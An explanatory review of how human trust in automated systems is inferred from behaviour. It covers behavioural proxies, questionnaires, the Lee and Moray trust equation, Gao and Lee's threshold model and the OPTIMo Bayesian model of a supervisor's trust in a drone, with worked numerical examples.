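# Measuring Human Trust in Automated Systems from Observed Behaviour

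## What trust in automation is and which behaviours are counted as signs of it

Automation is technology that does work a person would otherwise do, such as sorting information, making a decision or running a process. Examples include autopilots, fire alarms, parking systems, medical software and AI assistants. Since the 1980s psychologists and engineers have studied how far people trust such systems, because trust affects whether people use them well. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the automatic navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The crew may have trusted automation too much and the mill operators too little. Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it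 from what people do and sometimes from what people say about it.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve ..." when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Trust hardly matters when someone knows for certain what a machine will do or loses nothing if it fails. In the other standard definition, which comes from management research, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not the other can be monitored or controlled.

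These definitions place trust at different stages between belief and behaviour. Lee and See use a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues define it as an intention. The difference matters in practice because people weigh risk before they form an intention, so a patient can think well of a surgical robot and still be unwilling to let it operate on them. Lee and See prefer the attitude definition because it separates trust from other influences on action, such as workload and a person's confidence in their own skill.

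Suppose a driver uses a navigation app in an unfamiliar city. The app's trustworthiness is how often its routes are good, which doesn't depend on this driver. Trust is the driver's attitude toward the app, and reliance is the act of following its directions. A driver who thinks the app is poor may still follow it because they have no map and don't know where the station is. Another may think it is excellent but ignore it to take the coast road. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Lee and See add resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. If a driver trusts a superb app and a mediocre one about equally, their trust has poor resolution.

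Some sociologists would not use the word trust for any of this. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) presents their argument that trust between people involves mutual commitment, the possibility of betrayal, submission to the other's judgement, and a right to make claims on one another, and that dealings with robots have none of these. A robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray them, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intent to harm. On this view, researchers in robotics may be studying a person's attitude to a dependable tool and calling it trust. Lee and See's definition requires none of the four conditions, so people can still hold the attitude it describes towards a machine. The objection is stronger against moral trust, the belief that a machine is sincere or ethical, than against performance trust, the belief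 that it works.

### From behaviour to number

A behavioural proxy is an observed action that researchers use as a stand-in for trust. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) describe nine types and treat eye movements separately as a physiological measure. The table lists the most common proxies and weight of advice, a score from research on how people take advice.

| Behaviour | Usual score | Reading of a high score |
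|---|---|---|
| Use or non-use | Share of time or tasks left to the system | More trust |
| Intervention | Takeovers, corrections or stops per trial or per hour | Less trust |
| Switching to the system's answer | Share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer | More trust |
| Weight of advice | Fraction of the distance the person moves from a first estimate toward the advice | More trust |
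| Checking | Share of the system's outputs the person verifies | Less trust |
| Gaze | Number or total length of looks at the system's display or task | Less trust |
| Money sent in a trust game | Share of the starting sum sent to the partner | More trust |

Use is the simplest behaviour to record. If a person accepts four of five recommendations, the score is 0.8. This average does not reflect the order of events, so someone who accepts four times and then refuses after a bad error gets the same score as someone who is wary at first, refuses once, and then accepts the other four.

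An operator's intervention reveals more about trust than a lack of intervention does. According to Kohn and colleagues, John Lee and Neville Moray, whose work on a simulated factory shaped the field, proposed that operators lean toward manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic. If so, taking over is a sign of distrust strong enough to overcome that dislike. An operator who does nothing may trust the system fully, or may distrust it a little but not enough to switch.

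Agreement with a system is a weak measure of trust because a person can reach the same answer without relying on the system. If a person and a system each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of each other, they will agree on 68 percent of the questions even if the person never looks at the system's answer (both are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent). Some researchers therefore ask for the person's own answer before revealing the system's, and count only the cases where the two differ.

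Weight of advice applies the same idea to numerical estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user values a house at 200,000 euros, the software estimates 300,000, and the user settles on 240,000. The weight of advice is the user's shift divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice, here 40,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.4. A score of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it fully. The score is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the gap is zero, so the measure leaves out these cases even though the agreement may have made the user more confident. The score also measures only how far the advice moved the user, not why. A user who knows nothing about house prices may move a long way toward the estimate of software they think is mediocre.

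Checking takes effort or time, and some experimenters set the amount themselves. Kohn and colleagues mention a study that imposed a 30-second penalty on participants for each verification. Looking is a less demanding kind of checking, which eye trackers record in milliseconds. Gaze works best as a measure when the system's task has its own area on the screen or the road, and only at moments when trust is at issue, because a driver may look at the speedometer for reasons unrelated to the autopilot.

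Timing measures need careful interpretation because researchers count both fast and slow responses as signs of trust. They interpret quickly accepting a system's recommendation as trust. They also interpret a slow reaction as trust when the system fails and the person must step in, on the theory that the person had stopped paying attention. Evidence for this second interpretation is mixed.

The trust game comes from economics. A player receives a sum, say 10 dollars, and may send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. The player's trust score is the fraction sent, so sending 6 dollars scores 0.6. In studies of automation, the partner is the machine, and participants usually play the game after working with it for a while. Unlike with many proxies, the player has something real to lose. But the score also reflects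 the player's willingness to gamble, and sending money to a machine is quite different from letting it land a plane.

### Alarms and silence

People using an alarm system can respond to an alarm or to its absence. Researchers call responding to an alarm "compliance" and carrying on calmly while the system is silent "reliance". Because "reliance" also has a broader general meaning, "response to alarms" and "response to silence" are less ambiguous terms.

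The two responses depend on different errors. A person learns from false alarms that an alarm may mean nothing, and from misses, which are faults the system fails to announce, that silence may not mean safety. In an invented example, a machine runs for 1,000 hours and has a fault in 20 of them. With a sensitive setting, the alarm rings in 18 of the faulty hours and 82 of the sound ones, so only 18 percent of alarms are real, but only 1 in 450 silent hours has a fault. With a less sensitive setting, the alarm rings in 12 faulty hours and 8 sound ones, so 60 percent of alarms are real, but about 1 in 120 silent hours has a fault.

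A reasonable operator of the sensitive alarm would be slow to react when it rings and relaxed when it is silent. With the cautious alarm, the operator would react quickly to each ring and keep checking for problems in between. Averaging the two responses into one trust score could give both operators the same score, even though they behave quite differently and have good reason to.

The separation is unlikely to be perfect in practice. Someone who has sat through 82 false alarms may come to distrust the system's silence as well as its alarms. People also notice false alarms more easily than misses, which may go undetected until damage appears. The stakes affect behaviour too. A nurse may answer an alarm that is right 18 percent of the time because ignoring a real one could kill a patient, so the response is weak evidence that the nurse trusts the alarm.

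### Questionnaires

Researchers usually judge a proxy for trust against self-report, a person's own rating of their trust. Kohn and colleagues counted 30 measures of trust in automation, although the categories they list (16 self-report, nine behavioural and four physiological) add up to 29. The most common method was a questionnaire that researchers wrote themselves, often a single question such as "how much do you trust this system?" Such questions are quick to use, but few researchers validate them, and results from one study are hard to apply to another.

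The best-known published questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues introduced in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7. Despite two decades of use it had undergone little formal testing until McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, ran four online studies. (They cite the total from Kohn and colleagues as 30 scales, which is too many.)

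In the first study, 270 Americans each read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well, a very large difference. A second study with another 270 people varied the system's integrity instead of its performance and found gaps of 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. In both studies, a statistical model that included the trust score explained over 70 percent of the variation in people's stated intention to use the system. A general tendency to trust machines mostly went with higher scores, but a general tendency to trust people mostly did not. McGrath and colleagues then cut the scale to three statements, about confidence, reliability and trust, and the short form did about as well in two further studies.

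This is good evidence that the scale responds to differences in trustworthiness, but weaker evidence about behaviour. Participants in these studies did not use a system or stand to lose anything. They read a paragraph, rated their trust, and then said whether they would follow the system's advice, so the strong link is between two sets of answers that the same person gave minutes apart. McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour. A smaller problem is that the scale rises with both performance and integrity, so researchers cannot tell from a low total whether people think the system is incompetent or dishonest.

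Questionnaires also interrupt the task if people fill them in during it, and depend on memory if people fill them in afterwards. Kohn and colleagues report that the Trust in Automation Scale has been criticised for a bias toward positive answers, and that researchers still disagree over whether distrust is simply low trust or a separate thing. Scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to attach words to the scores of another questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, by asking people to choose among seven descriptions, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". Among 711 people asked about police facial recognition, all seven groups had distinct average scores. Among 227 people asked about paying by facial recognition, several neighbouring groups did not have distinct averages,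 so the researchers merged the seven descriptions into four. They warn against comparing scores across studies, since the system and the way a study presents it both affect the answers.

Some studies of trust may not be measuring it. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) examined 83 papers and found that researchers often failed to build their definition of trust into the experiment. If an experiment leaves out vulnerability, for example, researchers may record an opinion about software quality and report it as trust.

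### What else could have produced the action

Trust is a latent variable: a quantity that nobody can observe and that researchers infer from things they can. Kohn and colleagues describe the attempt to infer it from behaviour as an example of psychology's inverse problem, the task of recovering causes from their effects. The difficulty is easy to state in symbols:

action = f(trust, self-confidence, workload, stakes, cost of checking, instructions) + chance

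A single observed action cannot show how much a person trusts a system, because other factors that affect the action also vary. People who doubt their own skill hand tasks to the system more readily, which is why some models use trust minus self-confidence. Busy people leave things to the system because they have no attention to spare, and bored people may check it for something to do. People are more likely to do the job themselves when the stakes are high, and they check less if checking takes 30 seconds. Instructions can outweigh all of these factors. If an office manager requires staff to use a tool, the rate of use is 100 percent regardless of how much they trust it.

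In another example with invented numbers, an observer thinks an operator is equally likely to have high or low trust in a machine, then sees the operator let it run for ten minutes without interfering. Suppose operators with high trust do this 95 percent of the time. If the operator has little else to do, those with low trust might do it 40 percent of the time, and by Bayes' rule the chance of high trust rises from 50 to 70 percent. If the operator is overloaded, those with low trust might do it 80 percent of the time, and the chance rises only to 54 percent. An observer who does not know the workload therefore cannot tell how much evidence of trust the behaviour provides.

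Measuring trust therefore requires measuring these other influences or holding them fixed. A proxy should also pass three tests before anyone relies on it.

1. **It moves when trust moves.** The usual experiment makes the system more or less reliable and watches whether the behaviour changes. A proxy that cannot change fails at once, as the rate of use does in an office where use is compulsory.
2. **It stays put when trust does not move.** Here the experimenter leaves the system alone and changes something else, such as workload, the payoff for a correct answer or the price of checking. If takeovers halve when the operator gets a second job to do, the takeover rate is partly a measure of busyness.
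3. **It agrees with an independent measure.** Usually this is a questionnaire. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing every behavioural measure with a more direct one of this kind, and note that few studies do so.

The second test matters most for practical use, because workload and stakes change constantly outside the laboratory. The third is the hardest to interpret. When a proxy and a questionnaire disagree, as actions and ratings do in studies of pilots, drivers and evacuees, either may be wrong. Agreement is not conclusive either, because an easy task might raise both the rate of use and the ratings, whatever people think of the machine.

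### Families of trust models

A trust model is a rule for estimating trust from observations, and its estimate usually changes over time. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 and sorts them by method. Each paper proposed a trust model for robots or other artificial agents and tested it in an experiment or simulation.

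| Family | Papers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 54 | The same inputs always give the same trust value, often through a weighted sum of factors such as past trust, performance and faults |
| Probabilistic | 28 | Trust is uncertain, and the model revises the probability of each level as evidence comes in |
| Machine learning | 8 | An algorithm learns from data how to estimate trust or how to act on it |
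| Game theory | 2 | Trust follows from the payoffs that each party's choices bring to both |
| Mixed | 9 | The model combines methods, most often probability and machine learning |

Deterministic models are popular because they are easy to build and interpret. A weighted sum shows exactly how much a fault lowers trust, but it gives a single figure with no measure of uncertainty. Most probabilistic models are either Bayesian or Markov models. Bayesian models start from a prior belief about trust and update it with each observation. Markov models describe how a situation passes from one state to the next, and some of them treat trust as a hidden state that can be inferred only from actions, which makes them a closer fit to the inverse problem.

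These totals include robots' trust as well as human trust. Of the 101 papers, 50 model a robot's trust in others. Forty of these model its trust in people and 12 its trust in other robots, with two papers doing both. Ten of the 50 use two-way models, which also estimate the trust that others place in the robot. The review excludes models that researchers obtained purely by fitting a regression to trust ratings from an earlier user study. Its counts are therefore a better guide to what roboticists build than to the psychology of operators.

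Testing is limited across the field. Vinanzi and colleagues found that 55 papers tested their models only in computer simulation, while 30 used only real-world experiments. Only two papers compared their results with other published frameworks. When a model estimates a person's trust in a robot, researchers most often measure that trust with questionnaires, some given after every interaction and others only at the end of each experimental condition.

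## The simulated juice plant: predicting trust from performance and faults

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated orange juice factory. The plant pasteurised juice using two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could put under automatic or manual control. The simulation used heat-transfer equations and included the time lags and feedback loops of a real factory. Operators tried to produce as much juice as they could without burning it or having to recycle it. The set-up suits the study of trust because operators can choose between the automation and their own skill, and because experimenters can make a pump fail at any time.

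Each participant ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that the first 10 trials were for training, and that a pump stopped responding accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped steeply after each fault.

### An equation with memory

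Lee and Moray first fitted ordinary regressions, in which trust on a trial depends on whether a fault occurred in that trial and on how well the plant performed, measured as output divided by input. Both mattered. But a regression of this kind has no memory, so it predicts the same trust for a good trial that follows a breakdown as for a good trial that follows twenty others. Lee and Moray therefore added the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write the result as

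T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ₁T(t−1) | The share of the previous trial's trust that carries over |
| A₁P(t) | The effect of the plant's performance on this trial |
| A₁φ₂P(t−1) | The remaining effect of its performance on the previous trial |
| A₂F(t) | The effect of a fault on this trial |
| A₂φ₃F(t−1) | The remaining effect of a fault on the previous trial |
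| a(t) | Noise, meaning everything else that moved the rating |

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues class the equation as stochastic because of its noise term. However, it still predicts a single number, so in practice it works much like a deterministic model.

To illustrate the effect of the memory, suppose an operator's trust has settled at 8 and φ₁ is 0.5, a value that *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) takes from Lee and Moray's work. The other numbers are invented. A fault lowers trust by 2 points at once (A₂ = −2) and by another half point on the next trial (φ₃ = 0.25), while the plant's output stays the same. If the fault lasts one trial, trust falls to 6 and then climbs to 6.5, 7.25, 7.6 and 7.8. If the pump stays broken, trust falls to 6, 4.5, 3.75 and 3.4, and eventually settles at 3.

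In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation reporting four experiments with the plant, Lee (1992) found that the effects of both brief and lasting faults on trust ratings were spread over several trials. Researchers call this inertia. A rating taken straight after a fault therefore understates the damage to trust if the fault continues, and overstates it if the fault was a single lapse.

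The equation fits recovery less well. Because it is linear, it predicts that the rise in trust after a repair mirrors the fall after a breakdown, and that trust returns to its original level after enough good trials. But Gao and Lee report that trust in Lee and Moray's experiment did not fully recover when the pump became more reliable. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the equation does not explain why trust should be a linear sum, and that it applies only where someone has defined and recorded performance and faults.

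Yang and colleagues tested the imbalance between gains and losses of trust in a different task, with many more failures. They asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, the person answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, answered again and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Its failures changed trust more than its successes did. A failure also lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong, and a success raised it more when the person's first answer had been wrong. A single coefficient for faults can't represent this, because the same machine error lowers trust by different amounts depending on the outcome for the person.

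### What counts as a fault

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with a simulated pasteuriser, in which trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This supports giving faults their own term in the equation, separate from performance.

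When one function of a pump performed poorly, operators' distrust spread to its other function, but not to an independent component or to other systems. A single trust score for a whole plant would therefore miss these differences. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less closely they watched it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators likewise monitored untrusted controllers more often.

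Muir and Moray also tested a theory about where trust comes from, using a model that adds up a person's ratings of a machine's predictability, its dependability and their faith in it. The theory says predictability matters most at first, then dependability, then faith, but Muir and Moray found that faith mattered most at first. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt, from 2021, to repeat the study (*Trust in automation. Part II*) and records it as failed. In that attempt, dependability was the key factor, and participants used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original operators. The order in which trust develops is therefore doubtful. The failed replication is weaker evidence against the link between trust and use, because that link doesn't depend on the order.

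### Trust minus self-confidence

The trust equation predicts ratings, but a designer usually wants to know what the operator will do. In Lee's second experiment, published with Moray in 1994, operators also rated their self-confidence, their belief that they could run the plant well by hand. Their choice of control followed the difference between the two ratings. They tended to leave the controllers on automatic when trust was higher and to take over when self-confidence was higher.

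Suppose one operator has trust of 0.7 and self-confidence of 0.8, on scales from 0 to 1, and another has trust of 0.5 and self-confidence of 0.3. Trust minus self-confidence is −0.1 for the first and +0.2 for the second. If each uses the automation when this difference is positive and works by hand when it is negative, only the second uses the automation, despite trusting it less. Ranking the two by their use of the automation would therefore reverse their order of trust.

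Lee's time-series model of this choice explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. A third experiment with different faults gave similar support. These figures are high for a model of human behaviour, but besides trust and self-confidence, the model included how much the operator had used the automation before and a personal bias for each operator. If someone nearly always works by hand, these two terms will predict their next choice quite well, whatever they feel about the pump. However, Lee found that the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, so they did more than improve the model's fit.

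*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared automation with human partners in simulated process control. Trust was related to the division of work in the same way for both, but more weakly for human partners. How operators divided the work also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to their partner, but only when the partner was human. For example, an operator might keep a task to avoid looking lazy to a colleague.

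### From a belief to a switch

Gao and Lee wanted to explain how such a preference builds up and when it becomes an action. They borrowed from decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference grows until it crosses a threshold and the person acts. Their model follows Fishbein and Ajzen's sequence from belief to attitude to intention to behaviour.

It starts with the operator's belief, B, about how capable a form of control is. If the operator can see how that form of control is doing, belief moves toward its true capability, C:

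B(n) = B(n−1) + [C(n−1) − B(n−1)] ÷ b₁

If the operator can't see it, belief drifts back toward its initial value:

B(n) = B(n−1) + [B(0) − B(n−1)] ÷ b₀

A b₁ of 1 represents a perfectly clear display, and larger values represent worse ones. The model keeps separate beliefs about the automation and about manual control, which drive trust (T) and self-confidence (S):

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B_automation(n) + noise

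S(n) = (1 − s) × S(n−1) + s × B_manual(n) + noise

The parameter s sets how much weight new information gets, so a low s means strong inertia. The operator's preference is D(n) = T(n) − S(n). The operator switches to automatic control when D rises above a threshold θ, switches to manual when D falls below −θ, and otherwise stays in the current mode.

Suppose an operator's belief and trust in the automation both start at 1, self-confidence stays at 0.7, and there is no noise. Gao and Lee used b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27 for one of their conditions, and this example uses the same values. When a fault cuts the automation's capability from 1 to 0.2, trust falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.35 over the next four steps. It drops below self-confidence at the second step, but the operator doesn't take over until the fourth, when trust is 0.35 below self-confidence. If the automation is then repaired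 and the operator can see it working, trust overtakes self-confidence at the third step after the repair, but the operator doesn't switch back until the seventh. An observer who used the switches to date the changes in trust would therefore date both changes too late.

The differences of −0.1 and +0.2 in the earlier comparison both fall within the threshold (−0.27 to 0.27), so neither operator would switch modes. A snapshot of their behaviour might therefore show only which mode each had started in.

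### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who had run a later version of the juice plant for 38 four-minute trials. Faults affected the automatic control in one block of trials and the manual control in another, and grew larger during each block. Some participants heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise. The researchers simulated 100 operators and compared their use of the automation on each trial with that of the real operators. The model explained 74 to 79 percent of the variance in the four conditions. Gao and Lee chose some parameter values to fit the same data, so these percentages measure how well the model describes these operators, not how well it would predict the behaviour of new ones.

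They also changed one parameter at a time in the condition with the 79 percent fit, and the results are revealing:

| Change | Fit |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| No inertia in trust or self-confidence (s = 1) | 77% |
| Perfectly clear display (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |

Real operators spent nearly every trial entirely in one mode. Without a threshold, the simulated ones kept switching back and forth. The usage data are therefore good evidence that people are reluctant to switch, but they say little about how quickly trust itself moves, since removing its inertia cost only two points. The evidence for inertia comes mostly from the ratings. In the same condition the model's trust and self-confidence correlated with the average ratings of six participants at 0.90 and 0.86. In another condition the correlation for self-confidence was only 0.47,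 largely because one of the participants lost confidence drastically when a fault began. (Anyone rebuilding the model should know that the paper gives a noise variance of 0.1 for the sound condition, but a threshold of 0.27 follows from its formula only if 0.1 is the standard deviation.)

Gao and Lee also fitted a curve to the simulated operators' choices:

chance of using automatic control = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−5.13 × (D + 0.09))) percent

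The curve gives 49 and 82 percent for the two operators in the example. It gives 61 percent when trust and self-confidence are equal, because the simulated operators favoured automation, as the real operators had. The S-shape resembles what Lee and Moray found in people, although the exact numbers come from a simulation.

The two belief equations suggest why trust recovers quickly in some studies and slowly in others. An air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working even while ignoring its information, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators returned to repaired automation sooner when they could watch it from manual control, because otherwise they could not learn that it had improved. Gao and Lee propose this lack of information as one reason why trust in Lee and Moray's pump did not fully recover. A person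 who avoids a system long after it has been fixed may therefore be acting reasonably on old information, and showing them that it works may help more than asking them to trust it.

They list the input C among the limitations of their work. They used fault size to represent capability, but few real systems have a capability that fits on one scale, and many offer more than a choice between automatic and manual control.

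### Separate responses to good and bad performance

More recent work keeps the simple equation but lets its coefficients change. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. The supervisors set how widely the robots spread out. A wider formation moved faster but was worse at detecting survivors. The supervisors also did subtraction problems for points, so watching the robots left them less time to earn points.

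Before each session, participants filled in a 14-question trust questionnaire, which set the starting trust value. During the session they reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each change moved the recorded value by 5 percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused. Each participant did a short practice and two full sessions. The researchers fitted their models to the first full session and tested them on the second.

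The basic equation is close to Lee and Moray's:

T(k+1) = A × T(k) + B × P(k) + G

Here P is the recent rate of finding survivors compared with a longer-term rate, so it is negative when the search is going worse than usual. The three coefficients depend on which of six modes the system is in. Two modes, one for poor performance and one for good, cover most of the scale. The other four apply when trust is within 0.1 points of either end, and keep the estimate between 0 and 100. Engineers call this a switched linear model because it switches between straight-line rules. Adding trust from two steps back made almost no difference for any participant, so one step of memory seems to be enough here.

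Williams and colleagues then sorted participants into three clusters by how strongly their trust carried over in good and bad periods. They called 59.2 percent of participants ambivalent, 32.6 percent pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and about 8 percent optimistic (the reverse). These percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, not 51, so the optimistic pattern probably rests on four people. Even in the ambivalent group, the coefficient for performance was 24.2 in bad periods and 8.9 in good ones, so a given change in the search rate moved predicted trust nearly three times as much in bad periods.

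Both performance coefficients for the pessimistic cluster are negative, so within a good or a bad period, a better search rate lowers predicted trust. These participants may have reacted to something that happened to vary with the search rate, such as the stage of the session. It is therefore hard to read this part of the model as describing people who trust the robots because they perform well.

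The researchers compared models by their largest squared error for any participant in the second session. A single model for the whole population did worst. Models fitted to each individual did better, and so did all three cluster models. The pessimistic and optimistic cluster models had lower maximum errors than the individual ones. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the individual models fitting the quirks of the first session too closely, while pooling similar people gave steadier estimates.

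That is plausible, but the comparison favours small groups. The largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51, even if the model is no better. Comparing average errors for the same people under each model would be fairer. The practical case for clusters also depends on placing a new supervisor in the right one quickly. If that works, an interface could estimate trust with few interruptions, although the estimate would come from the robots' performance, not the supervisor's behaviour. Bayesian models address a separate problem, inferring trust from a supervisor's interventions. Unlike those models, or the Beta models that count successes and failures, this one doesn't measure the uncertainty of its estimates.

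### Arithmetic on ratings

All these models add, subtract or multiply ratings, and it is not clear that this is valid. A trust score of 8 is higher than 6, but nobody has shown that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. If the ratings only put levels of trust in order, many of the calculations depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. For example, if trust falls from 8 to 6 and returns to 7 on the next trial, it has recovered by half on the usual numbering. But if 7 is much closer to 8 than to 6, trust has recovered by more than half, and the carry-over coefficient should be different. Williams and colleagues' method assumes equal steps, because a reported change counts as 5 points whether trust is at 20 or at 90.

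Subtracting self-confidence from trust also requires the two scales to have a common unit and a common starting point. Someone who rates machines generously and themselves modestly might record a 7 for trust and a 6 for self-confidence but still prefer to work by hand. Gao and Lee go further and put trust on the same scale as the physical size of a fault.

If the difference between two ratings predicts who will take over, a designer can use it without settling what the ratings mean. Personal bias terms can also absorb some differences in how people use the scales. Accurate prediction is a fair defence of a forecasting tool, but it gives weaker support to claims about the mind, such as a claim that one operator's trust has twice the inertia of another's.

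Some findings also hold if the ratings give only an order. If trust drops from 9 to 6 in one trial and returns to 9 over the next three, passing through 7 and 8, the drop is larger than any single step of the recovery, however unevenly the points are spaced, because it spans all three steps. Ratings like these support the claim that trust falls faster than it recovers. The claim is less certain when the fall happens near the top of the scale and the rise near the bottom, as is often the case in comparisons between people who started at different levels. Researchers can also check whether their conclusions hold in models that use only the order of the ratings.

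## The supervised patrol robot: inferring hidden trust from interventions

Lee and Moray's equation predicts trust from how well a machine performs, without using the operator's behaviour. In 2015 Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek, roboticists at McGill University in Montreal, introduced OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model. It estimates a supervisor's trust in a robot from the robot's performance, the moments when the supervisor takes over, and occasional self-reports, and updates the estimate every few seconds. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) sets out the full model and gives newer results than the first paper.

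The robot was a simulated drone that flew over satellite images and followed a boundary, such as a highway, a forest path, a coastline or the shore of a fjord. The supervisor watched through the drone's camera and could steer at any time by pushing a stick on a gamepad. Letting go of the stick returned control to the drone.

Twenty-one robotics researchers, most of them graduate students, took part. After some practice, each supervised ten sessions of about a minute, covering each of five stretches of terrain twice. Every 5 to 10 seconds the gamepad vibrated to prompt them to report, by pressing a button, whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. After each session they rated their trust on a line with five labelled points. They were told in the tutorial to judge only the robot's performance and set aside any doubts about its intentions, so the ratings concern performance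 trust.

Participants earned points as the drone covered the boundary, but at only a tenth of the normal rate while they were steering. This discouraged them from taking over when the drone was doing well, but it also made their readiness to intervene depend partly on how much they cared about points.

When participants flew the same terrain a second time, they intervened about as often as before, but their trust ratings had changed significantly. Anyone who used the intervention rate alone to estimate trust would have missed that change.

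### The model step by step

OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, with a probability rule for each dependence. A dynamic one repeats the diagram at every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next. Trust is the latent variable, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model keeps a probability for every level on that scale. Xu divided time into windows, which lasted 3 seconds in the faster of two versions.

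| Symbol | Meaning in window k |
|---|---|
| T(k) | Trust, from 0 to 1 |
| ΔT(k) | Change in trust since the previous window |
| P(k) | Performance as the robot measures it: the share of camera frames in which it found a boundary to follow |
| I(k) | 1 if the supervisor took over during the window, otherwise 0 |
| E(k) | 1 if the task changed, for example from highway to forest path, otherwise 0 |
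| C(k) | Button press: +1, 0 or −1, often missing |
| R(k) | Trust rating, available only after a session |

(Anyone rebuilding the model should know that the thesis at one point defines P as the share of frames in which the robot failed. Its worked examples need the opposite.)

The first equation describes how trust changes with performance:

T(k) = T(k−1) + w₀ + w₁P(k) + w₂[P(k) − P(k−1)] + noise

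Here w₀ is a steady drift, w₁ is the effect of current performance and w₂ is the effect of a change in performance. The weights differ from person to person. For one participant they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029. While the drone worked well, this person's predicted trust rose by 0.0064 per window. It fell by 0.0118 in the first window of a failure and by 0.0089 in each window after that. A minute of good tracking would therefore raise predicted trust by about 0.13, and a minute of failure would lower it by about 0.18.

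P depends on the robot's own view of its work. A drone that follows the wrong shoreline still scores perfectly as long as it can see a shoreline. The supervisor may notice the mistake and take over, so interventions can supply information that the robot lacks. The second equation gives their probability:

chance of intervention = S(v₀ + v₁T(k) + v₂ΔT(k) + v₃E(k))

S is the sigmoid function, S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. An input of 0 gives one half, large positive inputs give nearly 1, and large negative inputs give nearly 0. The weight v₀ is the person's general readiness to take over. v₁ and v₂ are normally negative, because people intervene more when trust is low or falling. v₃ accounts for interventions unrelated to trust. For example, when the task changes, even a supervisor with complete trust has to steer the drone to the new boundary.

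Self-reports provide further evidence when they are available. The chance that the supervisor presses "trust gained" is

β + (1 − 3β) × S(κ[ΔT(k) − o])

where o is roughly how much trust must rise before the person reports it, κ is how sharply the chance increases around that point, and β allows for wrong presses. Xu added β because participants said they often hit a button by accident when the prompt came. The chance of "trust lost" has the same form with −ΔT(k) in place of ΔT(k), and "trust unchanged" takes the remaining probability. The model treats a rating, R(k), as the person's true trust plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

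In each window, the model combines these parts in three steps:

1. It shifts and spreads the previous probabilities according to the first equation, to predict trust from performance.
2. It multiplies the probability of each trust level by the chance of the observed behaviour and reports at that level.
3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

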